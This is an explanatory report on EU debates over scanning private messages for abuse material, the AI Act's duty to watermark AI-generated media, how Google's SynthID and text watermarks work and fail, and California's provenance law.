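Scientists have opposed the proposal in a series of open letters. More than 300 researchers warned in *Open letter* (2023), published by the digital-rights network EDRi, that large-scale scanning of communications would have a chilling effect on society and harm democracy. About 400 scientists from 33 countries signed a later letter, the third since 2023. They argued that surveillance on people's devices would be of little use and would endanger everyone's security, according to heise online's *400 scientists speak out against chat control*. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reported on 1 December 2026 that nearly 600 cybersecurity and privacy scientists had signed a new letter urging the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning.

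The number of signatures shows that opposition among specialists is broad, but the proposal has changed since the first letter. Earlier drafts could have required scanners on phones, and the technical objections to that are strong. Voluntary scanning of unencrypted messages on a server doesn't weaken encryption. The remaining objections are that it produces false positives and searches people who aren't suspected of anything.

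Lawyers, including some who work for the governments, also make the second objection. The Council's legal service considers the general scanning of private communications unlawful. It also objected to the compromise the Council's chair proposed in May 2026, because it still involved a general search of people's messages. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens in the Parliament, argues that courts would strike down any text that allows mass surveillance.

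Supporters point to the scale of the abuse. Digital Watch's *EU states strike deal on chat-scanning law* reports that hotlines around the world processed nearly 2.5 million suspected images in a year. According to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*, the Council argues that voluntary scanning helps identify victims, assists investigations and stops images from spreading further. The Commission adds that legal uncertainty keeps some companies from searching at scale, which a permanent law could fix. In December 2025 Eurochild quoted a coalition of child-rights advocates who wanted such a law to cover every form of child sexual abuse, including grooming.

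Some of this evidence supports narrower measures than its proponents want. The Internet Watch Foundation describes hash matching, which detects known images, as effective, already in use and protective of privacy. That is a reasonable argument for hash matching, but it offers little support for classifiers that analyse conversations. Spain's representative told the other governments that Spanish organisations had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. Most TikTok videos are public, and a platform can search public posts without opening anybody's messages. The Council's lawyers see no problem with voluntary scanning of public content.

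### Encryption in the last weeks of talks

In June 2026 Meister reported that the negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted content from the permanent law, which would probably rule out client-side scanning. However, according to a Council of the EU note written ten days later, the regulation covers encrypted communications but does not require companies to decrypt data or create access to it.

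If the law merely imposes no duty to scan encrypted messages, a messaging company might claim that it may still check them voluntarily on the phone before encryption. A law that excludes encrypted messages from voluntary scanning gives the company no legal basis for doing so.

Some governments disliked the exclusion from the start. France approved the temporary law in July but recorded its "serious concern" about the treatment of encrypted communications in a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). France called the wording very broad and stressed that the permanent law was a separate matter. In November, however, its representative presented dropping plans to scan encrypted content as a concession the governments had already made to the Parliament.

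That concession may not be final. On 1 December the French outlet Contexte published a leaked proposal from Ireland, which now chairs the Council. The German Bar Association says the proposal would remove the explicit protection for end-to-end encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning, and warns that this could permit client-side scanning.

The negotiators had already failed to agree on private messages at their sixth meeting, on 29 September. Alexandersson (2026) reports in *Chat Control 2*, a post on a Swedish campaign blog, that the Irish chair had no mandate to accept the Parliament's targeted orders. Some governments might accept lesser safeguards, such as written search plans, reviews after the fact, and searches limited to part of a service. By late November Ireland was considering bypassing the Parliament's negotiators and approaching the leaders of its political groups,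 though it denied having contacted those leaders.

The governments' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss a new mandate. Reuter's article that afternoon didn't report the outcome, and described a deal at the next trilogue, on 8 December, as far from certain. If the talks fail, the temporary law stays in force until April 2028.

### How far the scope has widened

The EU's temporary law still concerns only child sexual abuse, so the expansion to other kinds of crime that critics of scanning predict has not happened there so far. The Commission's 2022 proposal included grooming from the start, so the present argument over grooming is not about a target added later.

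The scope has grown in smaller ways. The negotiators have agreed that the permanent law should cover instructions on how to find, groom and abuse children. The compromise that the Council's chair put forward in May would extend voluntary scanning from messages to hosting services, such as cloud storage. An exception that the EU introduced in 2021 as a stopgap will now run until 2028, and the Council wants to make it permanent. Extending the exception gives governments more opportunities to propose new targets or places to search, though it doesn't add any by itself.

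Governments made these proposals openly, in legislation, so safeguards like Apple's, which guarded mainly against secret changes, would not have stopped them.

Votes have also kept the scope of scanning narrow. The Parliament refused client-side scanning, the Council gave up compulsory scanning after three years of argument, and the temporary law leaves out encrypted messages. These limits show that expansion is not inevitable, but they are easier to reverse than a technical barrier. The Parliament's refusal to extend the temporary law lasted less than four months, and legislators could end the permanent law's exclusion of encrypted messages by deleting a clause.

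## The EU AI Act's duty to mark AI-generated output

While EU institutions argue over who may search private messages, another EU law already applies to AI-generated media and requires no search of anybody's files. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, providers, the companies that offer an AI system under their own name, must mark the images, sound, video and text it produces in a form that software can read. They must also give people a way to detect the marks. Deployers, the businesses, public bodies and professionals who use such a system, must tell their audience about deepfakes and about some AI-written texts. (Other parts of the article cover chatbots and emotion recognition.)

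### Who must mark and who must disclose

Providers have to mark harmless output as well as deceptive output. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of a personal Christmas card with deepfakes. The generator's provider must mark the pictures, but the person who sends the card doesn't have to label them.

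The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-generated or AI-altered image, audio recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Deployers can't rely on the provider's hidden mark to disclose a deepfake, because the audience must be able to see or hear the disclosure without special tools, according to the European Commission's questions and answers, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Works that are evidently artistic or satirical need only a notice that doesn't spoil them. Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters such as politics or health, unless a person has reviewed its substance, not just its spelling, and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

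Providers need not mark the output of tools that only assist with standard editing or that don't substantially alter the user's input. Systems authorised by law to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime are exempt from both marking and disclosure. The guidelines also exclude computer code, very short outputs such as single words, and some technical material that stays inside a company.

The exemption for private individuals probably matters more than any of these. Someone who makes a deepfake for personal, non-professional reasons and posts it on social media is not a deployer, so Article 50 doesn't require them to label it. Other laws may still apply, for instance if the deepfake is defamatory. But the provider's mark is the only sign of origin that the AI Act requires on such a deepfake, and anyone who wants to deceive others has good reason to remove it.

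National authorities enforce most of Article 50. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems inside very large platforms and search engines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

### The December deadline

Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026, and deployers and providers of new generators had to comply from that date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers of generators already on the market until 2 December to start marking output.

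The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) turns the Act's brief wording into specific measures. The European Commission's (2026) list of signatories is the clearest public sign of how companies prepared. By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the part for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, which makes Grok, and the image generator Midjourney were not on the list.

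A company's signature doesn't show that its generators were adding working marks to their output on 2 December. Signatories test their own systems and have to give their documentation to an authority only when it makes a reasoned request. Outsiders can do little to check which companies met the deadline except try the detectors themselves.

Companies may also comply without signing the Code. The European Commission's web page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes the Code as adding no obligations to those in the Act. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in another way and may receive more questions from the authorities. Signing has limited legal effect because, under the Digital Omnibus, it creates no presumption that a company has obeyed the law. In the Code, "will" introduces measures that signatories must take, while "encouraged" and "may" introduce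 optional ones.

### Two layers of marking

For most images, sound and video, signatories must apply two kinds of mark. The first is a provenance record, with a digital signature and a time stamp, stating that AI generated or altered the content. The second is a hidden watermark, as a backup in case the record is lost. CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) includes an analysis by IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, concluding that C2PA is the only technology that fits the Code's description of the provenance record.

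Plain text can't carry an attached record, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words). A generator inside a closed product, such as a car's navigation system, has to apply only one kind of mark. Signatories may also replace the two layers with a single technique if they can prove it works at least as well.

Neither mark has to identify the user. The Code encourages companies to add the names of the AI system and its provider and the time of creation to the record, but to leave out privacy-sensitive information. If a user wants their name in the record, the company should preferably store it apart from the AI mark. The Code is less specific about what a watermark may contain, but detectors must report any additional information they find in one, which would make it awkward for a company to hide a customer number there. A time stamp could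 still help an investigator who has the company's account records work out who made a picture.

Companies may also keep copies or fingerprints of their systems' output so that they can recognise it after somebody removes the marks. The Code's first draft required this "where necessary", but the final version made it optional, according to a comparison of the drafts by the law firm Freshfields, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). Fingerprinting is the Code's name for perceptual hashing. An AI company would compare a file that somebody submits with a list of its own, mostly lawful, output, whereas Apple's scanner would have checked everyone's uploads for illegal images.

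Such a list can still be sensitive, because people use generators for private things. The Code therefore limits logging to outputs, gives users control over what a company stores and for how long, and requires companies to delete the logs once they have served their purpose. It creates no general commitment to keep users' prompts. Making the logs optional is probably the stronger protection, because the police can't demand a log that a company never kept.

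### Who runs the detector

Signatories must offer a detector for every kind of mark they use. If the public may see a generator's output, the public must have access to the detector, normally free of charge. A company can provide the detector by publishing a specification for others to build from, releasing a program, or running an online service.

To check a file for marks with an online service, people have to upload it, and some of these files are private. The Code tells signatories to use the files only to look for marks, apart from narrow exceptions such as preventing abuse, and to delete them immediately afterwards. Signatories may keep minimal data, such as traffic logs, for security. The Code also encourages designs in which the user instead sends data derived from the file that doesn't reveal the file's contents.

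The Commission's guidelines go further and favour detectors that run on a person's own device. Client-side scanning also runs there, but with these detectors the user controls the check. The guidelines describe detection as happening when a person wants to verify a particular piece of content. The person picks the file and sees the result, and the software doesn't need to report the result to anyone else. This answers the objection about surveillance better than a promise to delete uploads, because the file never leaves the device.

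Today a fact-checker who doesn't know where a picture came from has to try each company's detector. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together. They could agree on a standard way to send a query to the right detector, share a single detector, or add publicly readable information to each file about which detector to use.

The choice will affect the number of false positives. Suppose a service runs 100 detectors on every picture, and each detector wrongly finds a mark in 1 of every 1,000 unmarked pictures. If their errors are independent, about 95 of every 1,000 unmarked pictures will trigger at least one detector. A signpost would avoid most of these errors by sending each picture to only one detector. The Code asks companies to demonstrate low error rates but sets no maximum.

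### What policymakers expect of watermarks

Article 50 requires marking and detection to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. IPTC's analysis finds that no technical solution currently meets all four requirements. According to the Code, no single technique does in most cases, so it calls for two layers. The combination should still work after screenshots, cropping, printing and scanning, and, for text, paraphrasing. The Code notes that text watermarks may be unreliable and allows companies to restrict detectors for them to verified experts. It treats AI-content detectors as too immature to satisfy the law.

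Earlier lawmakers were often vaguer. In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) analysed 49 policy documents, most of them American, dated between January 2022 and early January 2025: 36 failed bills, 7 enacted laws and 6 other official documents. Two researchers coded each document for features such as which techniques it mentioned, whether it acknowledged that somebody has to detect the marks, and whom people were expected to trust. They found important mismatches between policy and what the technology can do. In public debate, people often use "AI watermarking" to mean watermarks, metadata or detectors. Six bills regulated AI without defining it, and some covered only deceptive media while others covered anything synthetic.

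Most of these documents never became law, and the study's period ended well before the EU finished its Code, which carefully distinguishes the techniques and requires detectors as well as marks. But the Code can't solve what Fábrega and colleagues consider the basic problem, that every available tool has serious technical limits and none can stop malicious content alone. They also explain why a legal duty may be necessary. In 2024 OpenAI reportedly held back a watermark for ChatGPT's text, partly because it might reduce use of the product, but it has now signed the Code, which requires one.

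The law also leaves a way to avoid marking. Article 50 covers AI systems, including open-source ones, but not the underlying models on their own. The Commission only encourages developers of these models to build in marking. A person with some technical skill can download a model and run it without adding a watermark. As with client-side scanning, the people most determined to deceive can avoid the measure most easily. But when they evade marking, the result is an unlabelled picture, and nobody has searched everyone else's files to try to catch them.

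### Why the Act orders no search

AI output can be marked when it is generated, without searching anyone's content. Platforms that only carry other people's content are neither providers nor deployers under the AI Act, so it does not require them to preserve marks or help people detect AI-generated content, though the guidelines strongly encourage both. The Act also leaves EU privacy law in force, including the ePrivacy Directive's protection of messages. The temporary exception to that directive covers only child sexual abuse, so a company that wanted to search private messages for AI marks would need another legal basis, such as its users' consent.

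The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, provides a further protection. Article 8 bars any general obligation on online services to monitor what they carry or store, or to look actively for signs of illegal activity. A national law that made platforms inspect every upload for signs of AI would probably conflict with Article 8.

The same law nevertheless pushes the largest platforms to deal with deepfakes. Article 35 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce the serious risks their services create. Its list of possible measures includes marking deepfakes prominently and giving users an easy way to report them. A platform can do much of this by reading the marks in files as users post them and by responding to reports. To find deepfakes that have lost their marks, it would have to run a detector over a large number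 of posts. Article 8 prevents governments from ordering general monitoring, but it doesn't stop a platform from choosing to check everything to avoid a fine.

These checks would mainly concern public posts. The Digital Services Act defines online platforms as services that spread information to the public. This excludes ordinary private messaging, though a public channel in a messaging app may count as an online platform.

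One provision of the Digital Omnibus comes closer to scanning than the duty to mark does. Since 2 December it has banned AI systems that generate child abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as general systems if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from them and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The regulation's examples of precautions include content classifiers, filters and mechanisms for detecting abuse. A company that runs an online generator therefore has a legal reason to examine what its customers request and receive.

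Those classifiers will sometimes block lawful requests, and a company could later use them to screen for other subjects, so the objections about false positives and scope expansion apply. But the search is much narrower than client-side scanning because it covers only what people do with one company's generator, not the other photographs and messages on their phones.

### Sorting and suppressing marked content

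Even if Article 50 requires no search, others could use the marks to restrict what people see. Once most generators mark their output, a platform can find it automatically and hide it, and a government can press platforms to do so. If a cartoonist used AI to mock a minister, the pictures would already carry a mark that a filter could detect.

Marks make it easier to sort synthetic pictures from real photographs. A platform that relied on AI-content detectors to hide synthetic pictures would also hide many real photographs, and a valid provenance record is much better evidence. The Code gives police forces, journalists, researchers and others free use of the detectors, with no limit on volume. IPTC expects outside companies to build automated checkers that work even on files that have lost their metadata. The plan also includes large-scale reading of public posts, since Recital 136 of the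 AI Act presents the marks as a way to help very large platforms meet their duties on deepfakes.

A mark shows how a picture was made, not what it depicts. The same mark appears on a cartoon, a Christmas card and a shoe advertisement. A censor who wants to remove criticism of a minister has to find pictures of the minister, and once able to do that, has little need of marks. The censor might still use them as a pretext, because removing "deepfakes" sounds more respectable than removing satire.

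Platforms are more likely to sort content for commercial reasons. If users complain about synthetic videos, a platform could show all marked videos to fewer people. This would also affect people with good reasons to use AI, such as a witness who disguises their voice. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain why they have removed or demoted a post, and most must offer a way to complain. These rules help a person whose real photograph is wrongly labelled, but they are less helpful when a post is synthetic and the platform has a public policy of demoting such posts.

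Article 50 doesn't require anyone to demote or remove marked content, so suppression would take a further decision by a platform or a legislature. That decision would be easy to carry out for public posts. Sorting private messages would also require access to their contents, which a mark doesn't provide and end-to-end encryption prevents. A scanner installed on phones to find child abuse images would have that access, and a software update could add a detector for the watermarks that AI generators had already applied.

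## Google's SynthID and the limits of invisible watermarks

Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, introduced the SynthID watermark for images in August 2023 and later extended it to sound, video and text. By October 2026, Google had added it to more than 180 billion images and videos, according to *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean internet company Kakao have also adopted it, and Google says support for Apple is coming soon.

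### How SynthID marks a picture

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the image version, which uses two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. Once a generator has finished a picture, the encoder makes faint changes to its pixels. The decoder later scores pictures on how strongly they seem to carry the watermark. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use the same encoder and decoder with any generator.

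To train the two networks, Google has the encoder mark a picture and a program randomly alter it, for example by cropping or compressing it. The decoder then has to distinguish it from unmarked pictures altered in similar ways. The training also limits how much a marked picture may differ from the original. A stronger mark survives more damage but is easier to see, and a longer message makes the mark both more fragile and more visible. Google put invisibility first. Its engineers compared marked and unmarked versions side by side, and aimed to do little better than guessing at which was marked.

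Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, the version for partner companies, on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of everyday alteration. They set the detector to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures. It found the mark in 99.98% of marked pictures when the strength of each alteration was random, and in 99.72% when each alteration was at its most severe. The best rival found 83.37% of its own marks in the severe test. Google ran the comparison itself, and it tested whether marks survive accidental damage rather than deliberate removal.

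### Setting the false-positive rate

The detector needs a threshold, a score above which it treats a picture as marked. Google can set one by running the decoder on pictures that it knows are unmarked. If *n* is the number of those pictures, and *k* is the number that score at least as high as a new picture, the detector computes:

*p* = (*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1)

Suppose Google compares each new picture's score with the scores of 9,999 unmarked pictures and flags the new one only if *p* is 0.001 or less. The detector then flags a picture only if at most nine of the 9,999 score at least as high, so it will wrongly flag about 1 unmarked picture in 1,000. A stricter threshold reduces false positives but misses more marked pictures. Google can also have the detector return no result for intermediate scores. The calculation is reliable only if the new pictures resemble the ones Google used to set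 the threshold.

Some other watermarks work by comparing bits. Suppose every marked picture carries the same 32-bit message. The decoder will read 32 bits from any picture, even an unmarked one. If the bits from unmarked pictures are as random as fair coin tosses, they will match the whole message about once in 4.3 billion pictures (2³²).

Compression and cropping cause the decoder to misread some bits, so a practical detector has to accept imperfect matches. This quickly makes false positives more common:

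| Wrong bits allowed | Chance that an unmarked picture matches | Expected false positives in 100 million unmarked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 4.3 billion | 0.02 |
| 3 | 1 in 780,000 | 130 |
| 6 | 1 in 3,700 | 27,000 |

Even these figures are too optimistic for many real watermarks. Gowal and colleagues warn that the bits a decoder reads usually don't behave like fair coin tosses, so they prefer to measure errors on real pictures. TrustMark's standard detector, for example, produces many false positives.

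A watermark detector still has an advantage over an AI-content detector. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) explain in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that a watermark detector looks for a deliberately added pattern, so its designers can often guarantee a low rate of false positives. An AI-content detector has no such pattern, so its error rate changes with the content. SynthID's decoder could also work differently on unusual pictures, but Google can include altered photographs when it sets the detection threshold.

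Google's public detector may use a stricter setting than the 0.1% false positive rate in the company's test. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector's help page describes false positives as very rare but gives no rate.

### Marking text

SynthID's text version puts the watermark in the model's choice of words. A language model often has several good candidates for the next word and normally uses a random number to pick one. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), a sentence about cold weather could continue with "overcast" or "grey". SynthID-Text replaces the random number with one computed from a secret key and the few preceding words. Anyone who has the key can repeat the calculation and see how often the words in a passage agree with it. Anthropic uses a version of this method for its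 Claude models.

Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* compares these choices to coin tosses. If a passage contains 200 choices between two equally good words, someone writing without the key will match the key about 100 times by chance. They will match it 117 or more times in about 1% of such passages, and 140 or more times in fewer than one in 100 million. The writer's style has little effect on these odds unless the passage keeps repeating the same phrases.

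The method works poorly on short passages and on text that leaves little choice of words, such as computer code and mathematical formulas. It is also vulnerable to editing. OpenAI announced its own text watermark in October 2026. Its detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a false-positive rate of 1%, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). In OpenAI's results for 400-token passages, the detector caught 92% of unedited passages, 66% after synonyms replaced a tenth of the words, and 17% after they replaced a quarter, according to the Korean news report *AI가 쓴 글 식별한다"⋯오픈AI, EU 규제 맞춰 워터마크 도입* (정, 2026).

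A false positive rate of 1% is too high for accusing individuals. A university that checked 10,000 essays by students who had used no AI would flag about 100 of them. Even a correct result can mislead, because the watermark shows only that a model chose many of the words. If a student writes an essay in Polish and asks Claude to translate it, the English version carries the watermark, although the ideas and arguments are the student's own.

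### Who may run the detector

In May 2025, Google announced SynthID Detector, a website for checking files for its watermark, at first open only to journalists, media professionals and researchers. Google had a security reason to limit access, because someone with unlimited checks can keep altering a picture until the detector no longer finds the watermark. They can also use a large number of the detector's answers to build an imitation of it.

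Google opened the site to everyone in October 2026, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. Google now limits its use in other ways. Users must sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, as Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*. Google also limits the number of checks per day, and the terms ban bulk checking by software.

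Access to text detectors is still restricted. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes a plan to give researchers access first. Anthropic also limits its text detector to selected users, including some businesses that need to check their own output. The EU's Code permits such limits for text, and the detectors' error rates are a good reason for them.

These arrangements protect the watermark but reduce the privacy of people who use the detector. A journalist who wants to check a leaked picture has to send it to Google from a named account. Google's site deletes the file after checking it, but keeps a signature of it for 24 hours. A detector on the journalist's own computer would avoid this, and the European Commission favours such detectors. But it would also give attackers a copy of the decoder that they could study indefinitely.

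Google's site checks only the files that people choose to upload, but Gowal and colleagues expect services to eventually run decoders like SynthID's on most of the content shared on the web, including social media posts and AI training data. They designed SynthID's decoder to be fast for this reason. Such checking would be a small addition for a platform that already reads public posts, but applying it to private messages would mean searching everyone's correspondence, however accurate the detector was.

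### When a mark identifies a person

A watermark may show only that a particular company's model made a file. Anthropic says neither its text watermark nor the key contains anything that could identify a user, an organisation or a chat. OpenAI says the result from its public checking tool doesn't identify who created the content.

A watermark could also carry a user's account number. A service with 1.2 billion users would need 31 bits to give each one a different number, and SynthID-O can store 136 bits in a picture. Gowal and colleagues describe using this space to distinguish models and customers, and mention users as another possibility.

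Numbering users would make false positives more serious, because a misread number could point to the wrong person. In Google's test, the decoder read 99.59% of SynthID-O's bits correctly after random everyday alterations. If its mistakes are independent, it would misread at least one bit of a 31-bit account number in about 12% of pictures. With 1.2 billion users, more than half of all 31-bit numbers would be assigned to someone. Error correction, which uses extra bits to detect and repair mistakes, could greatly reduce the danger, and 136 bits leave plenty of room for it.

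Even when the number is read correctly, it could expose someone who posted anonymously. Suppose someone uses an image generator to mock a minister and posts the cartoon anonymously. The police could ask the AI company to read the account number in the picture and provide the customer's name and payment details. They would not need to search anyone's phone, and the number might survive even if others cropped and reposted the cartoon.

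Such marks could help police find people who generate abuse images or impersonate others to commit fraud. But an AI company may already have records of what its customers requested, and investigators can ask for those in a particular case. A number in every picture would also expose every other customer, and the company could not remove it from copies people had already shared.

Invisible watermarks have a precedent in colour laser printers, many of which add a pattern of tiny yellow dots to each page, too faint for most people to notice. Xerox developed the technique in the 1980s to calm fears that people would use its colour copiers to forge banknotes. Few people outside the industry and law enforcement knew about it until the magazine *PC World* reported on it in 2004. The following year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, decoded the dots from one series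 of Xerox printers. The dots recorded the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. The group warned that no American law prevented the Secret Service from using them to trace documents unrelated to counterfeiting.

In 2017 the news site The Intercept published a scan of a secret report from the National Security Agency. Readers found yellow dots on it that showed when someone had printed it and on which machine. The FBI arrested Reality Winner, a contractor, for the leak. According to its court filing, the FBI identified her because only six people had printed the report and she had emailed the news site from her work computer. The dots may have played no part in the arrest, but they could have identified the printer without the print and email records. In 2018 researchers in Dresden released software that hides the dots.

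The printer dots show how easily a mark can be put to a new use. Manufacturers added them to every page because they couldn't know which pages would be forged banknotes, so the same dots could trace a leaked report or a protest leaflet without any change to the printer. An account number in a watermark would reveal more than a printer's serial number, because investigators with a serial number still have to find out who owned the printer and who was using it.

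### Keys that read only some marks

A company that wants others to read its watermarks normally has to give them a key or a detector that works on everything it has marked. Huang, Raffel and colleagues (2026), in *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models*, describe how people could abuse this. A business might give its compliance staff a key for checking published reports, which they might also use on colleagues' private drafts. Somebody could also scan a person's public posts to learn which subjects they ask AI for help with, and use this to target them with a scam.

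Huang and colleagues designed a watermark with more limited keys. When a model produces a text, a classifier assigns it a topic. The system combines this topic with a master key to compute a secret value, and uses that value to create the watermark. The company can issue a key that computes the secret value only for certain topics. An editor with a key for medical texts could detect the watermark in them, but a watermarked legal text would look unmarked. The company still holds the master key, and the editor can still misuse the medical key on medical texts.

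This design would protect people from many of those who might want to check their writing, but it would also make it easier to search for writing by subject. An ordinary watermark doesn't indicate what a text is about. Here, the company would have to classify everything its model wrote, and a government could demand the key for political topics and use it to find political writing. The design therefore suits a university or a scientific conference better than a service for the general public.

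Watermark keys are secret, like the lists used in client-side scanning. Whoever controls a scanner's list can make the scanner search for a protest photograph by adding one code. A watermark key can't be used this way, because a photograph that never went through a marking system carries no mark. Outsiders can also test a public watermark detector with their own photographs and with pictures they have generated, but they can't lawfully collect the images needed to test a list of abuse material.

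Two people who generate pictures from different accounts can't tell whether the hidden messages in the watermarks contain their account numbers, because only someone with the key can read the messages. An independent auditor with the key could generate pictures from many accounts and check whether the messages vary with the account. This would be much easier than auditing a list of abuse images, but the auditor would have to repeat the test because a company could start adding account numbers after any software update.

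### Removing or omitting the mark

In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved that, under two assumptions, no watermark can resist every attacker. The attacker must be able to judge whether an altered work is still as good as the original, and must be able to make small random changes that often preserve its quality. Enough of these changes will produce an equally good work without the watermark, even if the attacker doesn't know the key. The team also removed three existing watermarks from text. Their theorem doesn't show that removal is always easy, so a watermark may still be useful against people who make little effort.

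Experiments on images suggest that determined people can often remove invisible watermarks. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2024), Zhao and colleagues removed 93 to 99% of RivaGAN watermarks, which ordinary alterations almost never removed. In 2025, Kassis and Hengartner tested their removal tool, UnMarker, against several watermarks without access to the detectors, and even the most resistant watermark remained detectable in only 43% of images. They later reported a 79% success rate against SynthID, which Google disputes.

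Like the perceptual hashes that Jain and colleagues attacked, watermarks withstand accidental changes far better than deliberate ones. Some watermarks don't withstand even accidental changes well. According to Constantin, Reuters found in July 2026 that Meta's checking tool failed to recognise cropped versions of images from Meta's own generator.

Google can improve SynthID's decoder at any time, but it can't change the marks in pictures that people have already downloaded. If someone learns to remove or imitate one version of the mark, every picture with that version remains vulnerable.

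People can often avoid watermarks altogether by running an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, in a version that doesn't add them. Stability AI's original code for Stable Diffusion, a popular open image generator, added a watermark in a separate step after generating an image, and users could delete the line of code that added it. Developers can instead train a model to generate images that already contain a watermark, but someone with the parameters can retrain it to stop.

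Because so much AI content may be unmarked, Susser and colleagues argue that watermarks are more useful for measuring how much synthetic material is circulating than for judging individual files. They compare this to testing a city's sewage for a disease instead of testing each resident. With a detection rate *d* and a false-positive rate *f*, the share of marked texts on a website is:

share marked = (share flagged − *f*) ÷ (*d* − *f*)

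Suppose a detector has OpenAI's rates for short passages, catching 80% of watermarked texts and wrongly flagging 1% of the others. If it flags 8% of the texts on a site, about 8.9% are actually watermarked. Errors that would be unacceptable when accusing a student matter much less for this estimate, and nobody needs to know who wrote each text. But the estimate leaves out texts from models that add no watermark, and someone has to read a large sample of the site's content to make it.

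### Faking a mark on a real photograph

Forgery is the opposite attack: adding a system's watermark to content the system didn't make. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), spent less than $50 on access to a watermarked language model and learned enough to imitate its watermark. On average, more than 80% of their attempts to forge or remove watermarks succeeded. Müller, Lukas and colleagues, in *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (2025), forged image watermarks from a single watermarked picture, without access to the generator that made it. They tested two watermarks from academic research, not SynthID.

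Google tries to prevent forgery by making each mark depend on the picture that carries it, so copying the mark to another picture shouldn't work. Gowal and colleagues also suggest keeping a fingerprint of every generated picture. A detector could then require both a valid mark and a matching fingerprint, and a real photograph with a forged mark would fail the second test. However, this would require the kind of log that the EU's Code leaves optional, so stronger protection against forgery would mean less privacy for users.

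If watermarks contained account numbers, a forger could make it appear that a particular person had generated an illegal picture. This resembles the risk of someone planting false matches in an iCloud account, except that the forger wouldn't need access to the victim's account or phone.

A forged watermark can do harm even when it identifies nobody. Suppose a bystander photographs police officers beating a protester, and someone who wants to discredit the photograph adds an AI watermark to a copy and circulates it. A detector will correctly find the watermark in that copy, and people who see the result may dismiss the original as well. This trick becomes more effective as public trust in watermarks grows.

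Someone may not even need to forge the watermark. SynthID also marks pictures that people edit with Google's AI tools, and the detector can't distinguish a slightly edited photograph from an image made entirely by AI. Google's sample result uses the same wording for both, that the file "was made or edited with Google AI". A person could therefore use Google's tools to make a small edit to the photograph of the beating and get a copy with a genuine watermark. The bystander's best answer would be the original file, especially if the camera had signed it when the picture was taken.

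## California's transparency law and cameras that sign photographs

From January 2028, the California AI Transparency Act requires makers of new cameras and phones sold in the state to include a feature that attaches a record of origin to photographs, and to switch it on by default. The Act also covers AI generators and the platforms where people post pictures. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), a briefing for legislators, describes a three-step plan to label AI-generated content as fake, label much of what cameras record as real, and display both labels online.

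Legislators passed the Act in 2024 and have since changed it three times, so many descriptions of it are out of date. *Assembly Bill No. 853* (California Legislature, 2025) postponed the Act's start to 2 August 2026 and added the duties for platforms and camera makers. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more bills. Senate Bill 1000 (CalMatters, 2026) rewrote the rules for generators with immediate effect, and *AB 2713* (GovBuddy, 2026) revised the platforms' duties before they took effect.

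| Start date | Who has the duty | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Makers of image, video and audio generators | Add a hidden disclosure and offer a free tool that reads it |
| 1 January 2027 | Large online platforms | Detect provenance records and show users what they contain |
| 1 January 2027 | Sites that offer AI systems for download | Do not knowingly offer systems that add no disclosure |
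| 1 January 2028 | Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders | Add a hidden disclosure by default on new devices |

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day of a violation counts separately. If a court counted one violation a day, a company that ignored the Act for a year would owe about $1.8 million, much less than the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act.

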